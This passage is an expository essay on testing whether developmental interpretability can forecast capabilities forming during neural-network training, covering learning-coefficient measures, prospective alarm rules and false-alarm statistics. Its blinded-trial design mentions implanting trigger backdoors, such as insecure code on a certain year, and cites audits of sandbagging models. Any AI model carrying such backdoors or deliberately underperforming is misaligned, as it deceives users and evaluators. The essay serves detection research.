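# Testing whether developmental interpretability can predict what a neural network will learn

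## What does developmental interpretability claim to predict?

Developmental interpretability is the study of how internal structure forms in a neural network during training. Most interpretability researchers study a finished model to work out which parts do what, whereas developmental researchers trace when those parts appeared, in what order, and what they grew from. Proponents hope developers can use this to catch a dangerous capability while it is still forming, which might be possible if the internal change comes before the change in behaviour.

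A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, from a few thousand in a toy model to many billions in a commercial one. Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in examples, computes how wrong the outputs are (the loss), and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each round of adjustments is called a step, and the procedure is called gradient descent. A language model learns this way to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one point in training. By applying the same measurement to a series of checkpoints, a researcher can see how a structure forms. Some groups now publish their checkpoints, including those for the Pythia language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit such releases with making systematic study of this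 kind possible in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the wider field.

The average loss of a language model usually falls smoothly, but individual abilities often do not improve smoothly. Performance on one task can stay flat for a long time and then jump. If a model learns many small skills suddenly but at different times, its average loss can still fall smoothly. Some jumps also come from the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for nearly right answers will show a jump even if the model's underlying probabilities improved steadily. Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some reported cases, but they point to other sharp changes that researchers have seen in continuous measures and in the model's internals.

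People in the field call these changes phase transitions, a term from physics. They matter for safety because a model can gain a capability in a short stretch of training after someone has tested a checkpoint and before the company ships the model.

### Induction heads and grokking

Two examples come up repeatedly, and one is the induction head. Suppose a language model has to predict the next token after A B C A B. The repetition suggests C. Small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) make this prediction with two attention heads, components that let each position in the text fetch information from earlier positions.

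A previous-token head, in an early layer, attends to the token just before the current one. This adds to the position of the first C the information that B came before it. The induction head is in a later layer. At the second B, it uses that information to attend to the position of the first C, and copies C forward as the prediction. The circuit works for any tokens, including sequences that were not in the training data. A model with a single layer cannot form this circuit because the induction head needs the output of an earlier layer.

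Induction heads help a model learn from its context. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues measured that ability by subtracting the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th. The difference changes abruptly during the same narrow window of training in which the induction heads form, while the overall loss curve shows only a small bump. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed a two-layer model with about 3 million weights in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The previous-token heads of its induction circuit began to strengthen at roughly step 6,500, and the induction heads at roughly step 8,500. This is the best-understood example of a precursor, a structure that forms before the capability it supports.

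Grokking, the other example, is generalisation that appears long after a model has fitted its training data. It is usually studied in modular arithmetic, which works like addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The experimenter trains a network on part of the addition table and tests it on the rest. The network soon gets every training sum right, but for many steps it does little better than chance on the held-back sums. Then test accuracy rises sharply. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed such networks and found that they add using trigonometric identities. The circuit for this had been growing gradually throughout the plateau, while the network still relied on memorised answers.

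Grokking is an encouraging example for the field because the structure was present well before the behaviour changed. But Nanda's group had to understand the finished circuit before they could track its growth with what they called a progress measure, a number computed from a model's internals that rises as a mechanism forms. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

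### A broad sense and a narrow one

In the broad sense, developmental interpretability covers any analysis of a model's internals across checkpoints. *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in an online overview of AI safety research, uses the term this way. It lists, among other works, a study that tracks linguistic representations through pretraining without any special mathematical theory.

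The narrow sense dates from July 2023, when *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden, 2023) proposed organising the subject around singular learning theory. The paper credited Naomi Saphra, among others, with the broader idea of studying development. Timaeus, a research organisation that has pursued the narrow programme since October 2023, grants that one can study development in purely behavioural or mechanistic terms, but says that it has always focused on quantities from the theory. The programme relies mainly on two of them.

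### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, founded by Sumio Watanabe, deals with statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights compute the same function. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much freedom the weights have to vary around one particular setting without changing the function.

Picture the loss as a landscape over all possible weights, with the trained model at the bottom of a valley. Choose a small tolerance ε and ask how large a volume of nearby weights has a loss within ε of the minimum. Call this volume V(ε). As the tolerance shrinks, so does the volume, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent λ that governs how fast:

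V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out. A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so the weights can move a lot without harm. If the data determine all d weights, λ equals d/2, and each direction the data leave undetermined lowers it. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) therefore treats the LLC as a measure of the solution's effective dimension.

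An example with two weights, x and y, shows the difference. If the loss is x² + y², the points with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so the exponent is 1. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, works through the loss x²y² on the square from −1 to 1. This loss is zero along both axes, and the low-loss region is a cross around them. Its area is of order √ε · log(1/ε), which gives an exponent of 1/2 and a multiplicity of 2. At ε = 0.01, the disc has an area of about 0.03 and the cross about 1.3, out of a square of area 4. Reducing ε to 0.0001 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the cross's by a factor of only about six.

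Steepness plays no part in this. A loss of 100x² + 100y² also has an LLC of 1.

Why should the number move when a network builds something new? The argument runs through a formula of Watanabe's. Imagine an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it explains the data. After n examples, each region of the landscape carries a cost of roughly

n · loss + λ · log n

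and the learner concentrates on the region where the cost is lowest. With little data a simple region (low λ) can win even if it fits rather badly. As n grows the first term takes over. Suppose one region has a loss 0.01 lower than its rival but an LLC higher by 2. Leaving out smaller terms, it becomes the cheaper one at about 1,460 examples, and the learner switches over. In a toy network that squeezes six features into two dimensions, *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) puts the coefficient at 7 for a solution that represents five features and 8.5 for one that represents all six. The step fixes three more parameters, at one half each.

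However, real networks are trained by gradient descent, which is not an ideal Bayesian learner. In their 2023 proposal, Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that sudden changes in training and transitions in Watanabe's sense appear to be different things, but conjectured that most of the former are examples of the latter because the same landscape shapes both. Levine still considers it a central open question whether the theory's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent picks. So a bend in the LLC curve is an empirical signal with a suggestive theory behind it, but no theorem guarantees that it will appear.

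Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling. They start from the trained weights w₀ and take many small steps, each of which combines a pull towards lower loss, a pull back towards w₀ and some random noise. Then they compare losses:

λ̂ = nβ · [average of Lₙ(w) over the sampled weights − Lₙ(w₀)], with β = 1/log n

Lₙ is the loss on n training examples. The estimate is low if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The definition strictly applies only at a local minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) still apply the estimator throughout training, and report that it stays stable as long as the pull back towards w₀ is strong enough. Running it on all the checkpoints of their small two-layer model took about 200 hours on one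 graphics processor.

### Susceptibilities

A single number for a whole model gives no hint of where inside the model something changed. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduce a finer tool. A susceptibility is the first-order response of a measurement on one component to a small change in the data distribution. Take a model trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and imagine replacing a small fraction h of that text with computer code from GitHub. Let φ be the rise in loss when the weights of one attention head move and all the others stay put, and let ⟨φ⟩ be its average over weights near the trained ones. The susceptibility of that head to code is then

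χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, taken at h = 0

Computing χ doesn't require retraining the model. Baker and colleagues prove that χ equals minus the covariance between φ and the difference between the loss on the new data and the loss on the old. So they perturb the weights as they would for the LLC, and check whether the perturbations to a head that raise the model's overall loss also raise its loss on code in particular.

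The same calculation works for one token at a time. After standardisation, a negative value suggests that the head helps predict that token, and a positive value suggests that the head suppresses that prediction. Baker and colleagues did this for the sixteen heads of a 3-million-weight model, and the pattern of responses separated the induction heads from heads that handle common token combinations.

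### What the 2023 agenda promised

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* presents a modest and an ambitious version of its safety case. In the modest version, researchers would detect when structural changes happen during training, localise each change to a subset of the weights, and place it in the context of the model's other computations. They would then know when and where to apply existing evaluation and interpretability tools. In the ambitious version, developers could intervene to prevent misaligned values or dangerous capabilities from forming, or abort training when they detect such a transition. The later overview entry *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* goes further and refers to predicting when dangerous capabilities will emerge.

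The agenda lists four ways it might fail. Too few important structures might form in transitions, or transitions might occur too often for anyone to triage. Each transition might involve most of the network. Or the structures might be so isolated from one another that understanding them never leads to an understanding of the whole network. The list omits late detection, which seems odd for a programme that aims to abort training runs, since a signal might identify the right change only once the structure is complete.

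In a comment under the post, Mikhail Samin asked whether the authors expected to find the conditions that lead to a transition before it happens, and whether one could look at a network and see the algorithm that it will later grok. He also asked whether that would speed up AI capabilities, which Murfet's reply did not address. Murfet answered that training and test performance lag behind the transition. He said that in the group's limited experience, measures such as the learning coefficient seemed to show that a transition was under way earlier than performance did, for instance in the toy model with a handful of features. But he did not know whether this was early enough to detect structure formation "when it starts". He guessed that the information needed to understand a structure is present at the transition itself.

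A signal that changes before test accuracy gives some warning of a change in the network's behaviour. But the structure behind that behaviour may already be partly formed by then, so the signal may not give any warning of it.

### Four claims

"Predict" covers several things in this literature. It helps to set out four claims, each harder to support than the one before it:

1. A change happened inside the model.
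2. This is what changed.
3. A named structure will form at about this time.
4. A dangerous structure that nobody has named is forming.

Evidence for one of these does not establish the next. A bend in the LLC curve is evidence that something changed, but someone still has to interpret the change, as Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper. Their language model's training split into five stages. They found a matching development for each of the first four, such as the arrival of induction heads, but nothing significant for the fifth. The LLC fell in the third stage, and they could only suggest that interaction between heads might be involved.

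Forecasting what a network will learn takes more than knowing what changed in past training runs and in what order. For example, previous-token heads came before induction heads in one training run. To use the first as a warning of the second, we must also know how long the gap tends to be and how often previous-token heads form without induction heads following. Most of the field's evidence is retrospective, but *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) registered forecasts of induction heads before the data existed.

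Even a perfect record on induction heads would not settle the last claim, on which the most ambitious safety hopes depend. Howe limits the result to named capabilities with known precursors in small models. Other researchers had already analyzed the induction circuit, so it was clear which head to watch. For a dangerous capability that no one has yet seen, researchers have no finished circuit to study and therefore no known precursor.

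Measuring the LLC requires no description of the structure in advance, which Hoogland and colleagues present as its advantage over progress measures. But the measurement doesn't show what structure has formed. As far as anyone has shown, the coefficient could change in the same way when a model learns to match brackets and when it learns to deceive. A developer who halted training at every plateau in the LLC curve would have stopped a harmless two-layer language model at each of its stage boundaries.

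## What test would settle the early-warning claim?

To test whether an internal signal gives useful warning, researchers have to fix the alarm rule before applying it to training runs whose outcomes are still unknown, then count false alarms as well as correct ones. So far they have mostly analyzed runs whose outcomes they already knew, and Barez and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown the LLC predicting a transition in advance.

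A signal that rose before the change in every run examined may also rise in runs where no change follows. A study that works backwards from known changes includes none of those runs, so it can't show how reliably a rise in the signal predicts a change.

### Why successes alone prove little

Ecologists ran into this problem while looking for signs that a lake, fishery or coral reef is about to collapse. In theory, a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its measurements vary more widely (rising variance) and each one is more like the one before (rising autocorrelation). Researchers often tested these two signs on historical records of collapses.

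Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that selecting records because they end in collapse can be enough to produce the warning signs. They simulated an animal population that tends to return to a healthy size but dies out if it falls below a critical one. They kept conditions constant, so no tipping point was approaching. Even so, 266 of the simulated populations died out by chance. In the data before those collapses, variance and autocorrelation were more likely to trend upwards than in the simulations as a whole.

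This happens because a population near its healthy size tends strongly to return to it. It can cross the critical size only through a quick run of losses with few recoveries, and that run raises both statistics at the end of the record. The apparent warning was the start of the chance decline itself, and it would have been useless as a forecast because a population that had begun such a decline was still likely to recover.

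Boettiger and Hastings named the error after a California trial. An expert witness put the chance that a random person would match the culprit's description at less than 1 in 12 million, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched it. But a city of millions might contain several such people, so a man who matched could still be innocent. Similarly, the chance of a signal before a known collapse is different from the chance of a collapse after a signal. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) draws this distinction for honeybee colonies, where only the latter is useful to a beekeeper.

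The analogy with neural networks is imperfect because training pushes a network steadily in some direction, unlike the conditions in that simulation, but the selection works the same way. Suppose a researcher gathers checkpoints from twenty models that all learned a skill, and finds a measurement that changed in every model before the skill appeared. The measurement might track the skill as it forms, or it might change at that stage of training in any model, including those that never learn the skill. Studying twenty more models that learned the skill would not help show which explanation is right.

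The specificity of the signal also matters. Boettiger and Hastings tried a second method on the same collapses, fitting equations that describe the approach to a tipping point, and none of the 266 gave a false sign. By analogy, an alarm based on a known mechanism, such as previous-token heads, should be less prone to the bias than one triggered by any fluctuation in an overall metric. Boettiger and Hastings warned, however, that the fitted equations can also be biased. To address this, they proposed replication, which means running the same system many times and keeping every run. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified whole classes of systems that always show the warning signs but never have a transition, which is a reason to test other kinds of systems too.

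### A registered timing forecast

One early-warning claim is that a named structure, such as the induction heads of a small language model, will form at about a certain time. Testing it requires training a set of small models from different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the data. The definitions below largely follow Howe.

The team begins by defining the event as the moment when the capability first crosses a behavioural threshold. Howe required repetition within a sequence to lower the model's loss by at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. The threshold should be an absolute number. If it is instead half of the run's best score, the team can't date the event until the run ends, and one outlier late in training can change the date.

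The team next writes the alarm rule, which specifies which internal measurement to take, how often, and what value triggers the alarm. The rule can use only the checkpoints saved so far, and the alarm can sound only once per run. The lead time is the number of training steps from the alarm to the event. An alarm after the event gets no credit, and a run in which the event arrives without an alarm counts as a miss. The team may try any number of thresholds on a first batch of runs, the calibration runs, but must choose one before training the test runs.

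The test must include blocked runs, in which the capability cannot form. To block induction, the team can remove all repetition from the training text or give the model only one layer. The false-alarm rate is the share of blocked runs in which the alarm sounds. Runs that ended before the capability formed cannot be used to measure this rate, because the capability may have been about to form and the alarm may have been right. So far, only Howe's forecasting programme has used blocked runs.

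A blocked run should otherwise resemble a normal one as closely as possible. Suppose the rule tracks previous-token heads, and removing the repetition also makes those heads useless, so they never form. The rule will then raise no alarm, but that result is little evidence of how it would perform in a training run where previous-token heads are useful for something else. A harder test makes the precursor useful for another purpose while still blocking the capability.

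The forecast also needs to be compared with two simpler ones. The first uses the training loss, which every developer already records, and issues a warning when the loss falls below a chosen value. The second predicts that every run will have its event at the average step of the calibration runs. This second forecast may be hard to beat, since Barez and colleagues cite a comparison of runs from different seeds in which capabilities generally emerged at similar stages, with some exceptions. If every event falls within a few hundred steps of the average, an internal signal can add little to that forecast.

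The team should compare lead times as well as correlations. A rule based on the loss could signal each event only as it happens. It would still put all the runs in the right order, from earliest event to latest, so its correlation would be perfect, but it would give no early warning.

Finally, the team applies the frozen rule to the test runs once and publishes every result. If it then adjusts the threshold, it needs new test runs, because the old ones have been used for calibration. The claim fails for this capability if the alarm sounds about as often in blocked runs as in normal ones, or if the loss curve gives as much warning time with as few false alarms.

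### Putting an interval on the forecast

A forecast of "between steps 6,850 and 7,150" is easier to mark wrong than "around step 7,000" because it has definite limits. Split-conformal prediction is a simple way to choose the width of such an interval, and it can be applied to event times. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the general method.

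Suppose the rule forecasts that the event will come 1,000 steps after the alarm. The team applies it to n calibration runs, notes by how many steps each forecast missed, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. To cover a share 1 − α of future events, it takes the error in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The interval for a new run is the forecast plus or minus that error.

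With 15 calibration runs and a target of 90%, the formula gives 16 × 0.9 = 14.4, which rounds up to 15, so the largest of the 15 errors sets the interval. If the errors range from 10 to 150 steps, every new forecast gets a margin of 150 steps either way. A single run that missed by 900 steps would widen the margin to 900. With fewer than nine runs, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of errors, and no finite interval has the 90% guarantee.

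The guarantee comes from ranking the errors of all 16 runs by size. If the new run comes from the same process as the 15 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 16 places. It is the largest with probability 1/16, so the interval contains the event with probability 15/16, or about 94%. This requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

But that figure is an average over all the sets of 15 runs the team might have drawn, and *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) stresses that the guarantee controls only this average. For any one set of 15, the true coverage is a random draw from a Beta(15, 1) distribution. It has about a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of being below 90%, and a 5% chance of being below 82%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration points, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. It is easy to collect that many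 photographs, but that many training runs would be very expensive.

Good coverage is also weak evidence that the signal works. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even if the underlying scores are random noise, because the method compensates with wider sets. The calendar forecast, which ignores the model's internals, would also cover nine events in ten. An internal signal is useful if its intervals are narrower than the calendar forecast's and its alarms come earlier than those based on the loss.

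A method can also achieve good average coverage while failing on the worst cases. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a method that always succeeds on one group of people, who make up 90% of the population, and always fails on the other 10%, so its coverage is exactly 90%. Similarly, if one training run in ten took an unusual path, the intervals could be wrong for all of those runs, which may be the ones a safety team most wants to catch. The guarantee also no longer holds if the new run comes from a different process, for instance because someone changed the learning rate or the data, and companies rarely train two commercial models the same way.

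### Held-out data, frozen rules and outside registries

Researchers describe several safeguards as if they made a test prospective, but they offer different amounts of protection.

The weakest safeguard is a held-out test set, which is data the researcher sets aside and uses only for the final check. It catches overfitting, where a rule fits quirks of the examples used to build it, but it does not stop the researcher from choosing a question that makes the model look accurate. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from social media. A model that predicts whether a post will receive at least ten re-posts can be almost 100% accurate, because very few posts do. A model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tries both versions can publish only the first.

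Holding out a test set doesn't prevent researchers from looking at it more than once. When Hofman and colleagues asked six doctoral students who used machine learning what they would do after a disappointing test result, half described steps that involved going back to the test data. The risk is greater with checkpoints. If a team splits thirty finished training runs into fifteen for calibration and fifteen for testing, all thirty outcomes already exist when it chooses the rule, and someone on the team may have seen them.

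A team cannot tune its early-warning rule to the test outcomes if it fixes the rule and the scoring before training the test models. Readers still have to trust that the team fixed them first, and that it did not fix several rules and report only the one that worked.

Registration addresses the first of these worries by leaving a dated record. The record may be in the authors' own code repository, as Howe's is. This is much better than nothing, especially if the authors publish the repository as they go, but they control it, and the usual software lets them set the date on an entry. If they register the plan with OSF or AsPredicted, third-party services that time-stamp research plans, they cannot backdate it or quietly edit it.

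An outside time stamp does not guarantee that a team will report its failures. Both services let authors keep a plan private until they choose to release it, so a team could register ten plans and reveal one. For this reason, *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists three requirements: authors must specify the design and analysis in advance, post them where others can find them before seeing the outcome, and report every planned analysis. A registered report is a stronger safeguard. *Lessons learned*, a neuroimaging centre's account of its move to reproducible science, explains that a journal reviews the plan before the study begins and, if it accepts the plan, guarantees to publish the result.

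*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* cites a check of 16 psychology papers with public plans, which found frequent deviations from those plans, and argues that registration cannot ensure statistical rigour. That seems right. A team could register a forecast with the best service available, include no blocked runs, and still learn nothing about false alarms. Registration lets a reader see which choices the team made before it had the data, but the rigour of the test depends on its design.

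Hofman and colleagues propose registering in two phases, which suits a timing forecast well. The team would register the event, the measure of success and the rivals before the calibration runs, then the threshold and the interval before the test runs. In the second registration, it would also list any changes to the earlier plan and state whether anyone has had access to test outcomes.

### A precedent from scaling

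OpenAI has already made a forecast of roughly this kind without looking inside the model. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of problems solved by writing short Python programs. It registered the prediction before training ended and used only information from before training began.

The method was extrapolation from smaller models. OpenAI trained them with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and fitted a curve to their results:

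−average of log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

C is the amount of computation used in training, and α and k are constants that OpenAI estimated from the small models. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and those for most of the other groups were almost as good. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Shortly after training started, OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's own computer code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. That forecast was also very close.

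This prediction could have failed, but it concerned one model's final score and had no false-alarm rate, and the report does not mention an outside registry. For early warning, the most important limitation is the exclusion of the hardest problems. OpenAI could fit the curve only to problems that the small models solved at least occasionally. If a capability appears suddenly in a large model, there is no earlier trend to extend because the small models never solved the problems that require it.

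OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remain hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested scaling curves by backtesting, which means using models trained with less computation to predict the already known score of a model trained with more. On the benchmark studied, the forecasts were useful only if the models used to make them had at least about a hundredth of the target's computation. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained* (2024) explains that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how much probability the model puts on each wrong option as well as on the right one, so a forecaster has to predict all of them.

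Developmental interpretability also has to predict better than scaling curves do. Where small models already show some skill, a developer can forecast from their scores and may not need to examine internals. Internal signals would be most valuable where the behavioural score is still zero.

### A blinded trial with implanted behaviours

To forecast when a structure will appear, a team must already know which structure to look for. The more ambitious claim is that developmental methods can reveal a dangerous structure that nobody has named. To test that claim, one group has to know what the structure is while another does not.

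1. A training team makes 40 runs from the same starting model. For each run, it flips a coin to decide whether the training data will include an implanted behaviour. This might be a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on a trigger, such as writing insecure code whenever the prompt mentions a certain year.
2. Every run without an implant gets a decoy, a harmless change of similar size that starts at the same step. The model might learn to answer in verse whenever the prompt mentions a certain city.
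3. The team picks a cut-off before the implanted behaviour shows up in tests, even with the trigger. It copies the checkpoints up to that point, labels them with random codes and removes dates, file names and training logs.
4. An analysis team, which has never seen the training data, studies the coded checkpoints. For each run it commits to a verdict, implant or no implant, and describes the behaviour that it expects. It deposits all this with a third party.
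5. The training team completes the runs and checks that the implants really produced the behaviour. Then it breaks the code, and someone outside both teams scores the verdicts.

The cut-off makes this a test of early warning rather than an audit of finished models. Researchers have already carried out several such audits, and the rules they used are a useful guide to blinding. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which concerns models that deliberately underperform on tests, the analysts could not see which models had the behaviour or how the other team had trained them. They also had to avoid working out which original models the models came from, and to report any accidental exposure. For comparison, they had one weaker model that they knew to be benign.

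The decoys matter because any change to the training data leaves traces. Suppose that 20 of the 40 runs have an implant, 10 have a decoy and 10 have no change. A method that detects unusual changes but can't tell an implant from a decoy would flag the 20 implants and the 10 decoys and clear the other 10. It would get 30 of the 40 verdicts right and look impressive. If all 20 runs without an implant had a decoy, the same method would flag every run and get 20 right, which is no better than guessing.

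The test should count as a success if the analysts get at least 26 of the 40 verdicts right. A coin flip decided each run, so a guesser has an even chance on each verdict. The probability of guessing at least 26 correctly is 4.0%, which meets the usual 5% level of significance, while the probability for at least 25 is 7.7%.

A useful method could still score below 26. If the analysts' true accuracy were 65%, they would reach 26 only a little more than half the time. At 80% they would almost always pass, so a failure would be strong evidence that their true accuracy is lower than that. The organisers should decide beforehand what accuracy they want the test to detect and choose the number of runs accordingly.

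The trial also needs a comparison group of analysts who receive the same coded checkpoints but may only prompt the models and read the answers. If this group does as well as the first, the internal measurements have added nothing.

Even a clear pass would be only limited evidence that a method can detect unintended behaviours, because a deliberately implanted behaviour may leave cruder traces than one that arises from ordinary data. A clear failure is easier to interpret. If a method cannot find implants of ordinary strength when the analysts know that about half the runs have one, developers have little reason to trust it to find behaviours that nobody planted.

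### How many clean runs, and what an alarm is worth

Suppose an alarm stays silent in every clean run, meaning a run in which the thing it warns of never develops. How low must its false-alarm rate be? If the true rate is p, the chance of n silent runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Howe's programme had 33 blocked runs. For n = 33 the formula gives 8.7%, so 33 clean runs without an alarm are still compatible with a false alarm in one run in eleven or twelve. To lower the bound to 1%, a team needs 299 clean runs without an alarm.

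The chance that an alarm is true also depends on how common dangerous runs are, which nobody knows. As an illustration, suppose that one run in a hundred is dangerous and that the alarm sounds in 90% of dangerous runs (its sensitivity). Out of 1,000 runs, 10 are dangerous and the alarm sounds in 9 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 8.7%, it also sounds in about 86 of the 990 harmless runs. So 9 of about 95 alarms are true, or about 9%. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of clean runs.

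| Clean runs, none with an alarm | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are true at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3% |
| 33 | 8.7% | 9% |
| 59 | 5% | 16% |
| 299 | 1% | 48% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 90% |

These figures are worst cases. An alarm with a perfect record in 33 runs may have a true false-alarm rate far below 8.7%, but 33 runs are too few to establish that. The same arithmetic applies to the blinded trial. Analysts who get 26 of 40 verdicts right would have a statistically significant result. If their mistakes were spread evenly, their sensitivity would be 65% and their false-alarm rate 35%. If one run in a hundred were dangerous, fewer than 2% of their alarms would be true, which is too few for a company to base decisions on them.

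Raising an alarm's threshold lowers its false-alarm rate but makes it miss more real events. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends plotting the share of real events detected against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A report that an alarm caught nine events in ten means little unless it also gives the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

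The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe earlier work on forecasting whether a model will memorise a particular text, which argued for catching as many cases as possible. In that setting, a false alarm wastes a cheap trial run, while a miss means a full-size model leaks the text. If an alarm during training only prompts a day of extra testing, a developer could tolerate ten false alarms for each true one. If it stops a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, people will start to ignore the alarms long before there have been ten false ones.

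All these bounds assume that future runs resemble the tested ones. A bound from thirty-three blocked runs of one small architecture, trained on artificial text, applies to more runs of that kind. Howe trained 118 small language models on a single consumer graphics card, so almost any laboratory could do 299 clean runs of a toy model. A company that trains a commercial model usually has one run of it and no blocked copies, so it would have to assume that the false-alarm rate from smaller models applies to its own.

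## Which findings were fitted after training had finished?

Almost all of the well-known findings were fitted after training had finished. The researchers already had a finished model or a full set of checkpoints when they made at least one choice that a forecaster must make in advance, such as what to measure, where to set the threshold or which runs to count. This doesn't make the findings false, but which choices relied on knowing the outcome affects whether a signal can be used to predict. Some of these signals could become forecasts with little extra work, while others can't be used until the event has happened.

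### Circuits traced back from the finished model

Olsson and colleagues linked induction heads to in-context learning by looking back over checkpoints from all of training. Barez and colleagues place the change between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Before that, the models predict from token frequencies and do no better on a sequence that has already appeared.

The induction heads form at the same time as the ability, so any advance warning has to come from the previous-token heads. Watching for a sudden change in a single head might not work either. Barez and colleagues cite a controlled study in which many heads gradually became induction-like and only their combined effect changed sharply. Olsson's group also changed the architecture to alter when the circuit forms, but that experiment tested causation rather than prediction.

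In their work on grokking, Nanda's group used knowledge of the outcome at an earlier stage, when they derived the progress measures from the finished circuit, so nobody could have defined those measures during the first such run. A researcher could now make a real forecast by choosing a threshold that would signal grokking and then training new networks on the same task, but only for a task whose solution is already known.

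A measure built from the final circuit can also miss a structure that formed partway through training and then disappeared. Barez and colleagues describe induction heads that later turn into heads that pick up a task from a few examples. They also describe synthetic settings in which in-context learning appears and then gives way to stored knowledge while the loss is still falling.

Naomi Saphra's essay *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes a case in which structure more clearly preceded behaviour. In BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words, some attention heads come to link a verb to its subject or object. Saphra and her co-authors retrained the model from three random seeds and found that this pattern appeared abruptly at about step 20,000. Scores on a grammar test jumped just after the pattern peaked.

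The internal structure did come first, but the loss dropped steeply as it formed, so a developer watching only the loss would have seen a sign just as early. Researchers can easily leave the comparison with the loss curve out of a retrospective study, because they already know which internal change to look at.

### How the learning coefficient was divided into stages

Hoogland and colleagues provide the strongest retrospective evidence for the LLC, because they did not choose their stage boundaries to fit events they already knew about. They smoothed the LLC curve lightly and computed its slope against the logarithm of training time. They marked a boundary wherever the slope came closest to zero and fell below a small threshold. They searched for matching changes in the model's structure and behaviour only after they had set the boundaries.

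That search failed for the language model's fifth stage. Hoogland and colleagues also ran the procedure on a transformer with about 50,000 weights, which has to work out a linear rule from examples in its input. The transformer first learned the best answer that ignores the examples, then learned to use them, and later specialised in the kinds of problem it was trained on. The LLC curve separated these periods, but measures of the loss landscape's curvature showed no clear boundaries. Training from other seeds gave similar divisions.

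Knowledge of the outcome still influenced the study at several points. Hoogland and colleagues chose a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers because earlier researchers had found induction heads in that architecture, so they knew what to look for. They also used different behavioural measures for the two models. With enough measures, at least one is likely to change during any given stage, and nobody specified in advance which change would count as a match or how close it had to be.

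Even if every match were perfect, the boundaries between stages would be recognised late during a live run. The point where the slope is closest to zero can be identified only after the slope has grown again, so someone monitoring the run would learn that a stage had ended when the next was already under way. Smoothing adds to the delay if it uses measurements from both sides of each point. The published boundaries come from complete curves, so they don't show how early someone could have drawn them during training.

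The LLC estimate depends on settings that the researcher picks: the number of examples, the sampler's step size, the weight given to the loss, and the strength of the pull back towards the trained weights. The researcher needs checkpoints from the whole of training to check that the pull is strong enough for stable estimates. The settings also can't be tuned against a correct answer, because nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, as Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They say they cannot guarantee that their estimates are accurate, but they expect heads with higher estimates to have higher LLCs.

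A ranking is enough to compare heads within one model. An alarm with a numerical threshold requires more, because the same settings would have to give comparable numbers in a run they weren't tuned on.

### Why ablations and clustering don't test a forecast

Wang and colleagues studied the same kind of two-layer language model, but measured its parts separately. Their refined LLC holds most of the weights fixed and varies only those of one component, V, such as a single attention head. It can also use different data, q′, from the data the model trained on. If vol(ε) is the volume of settings of V that change the loss on q′ by less than ε, the refined LLC is

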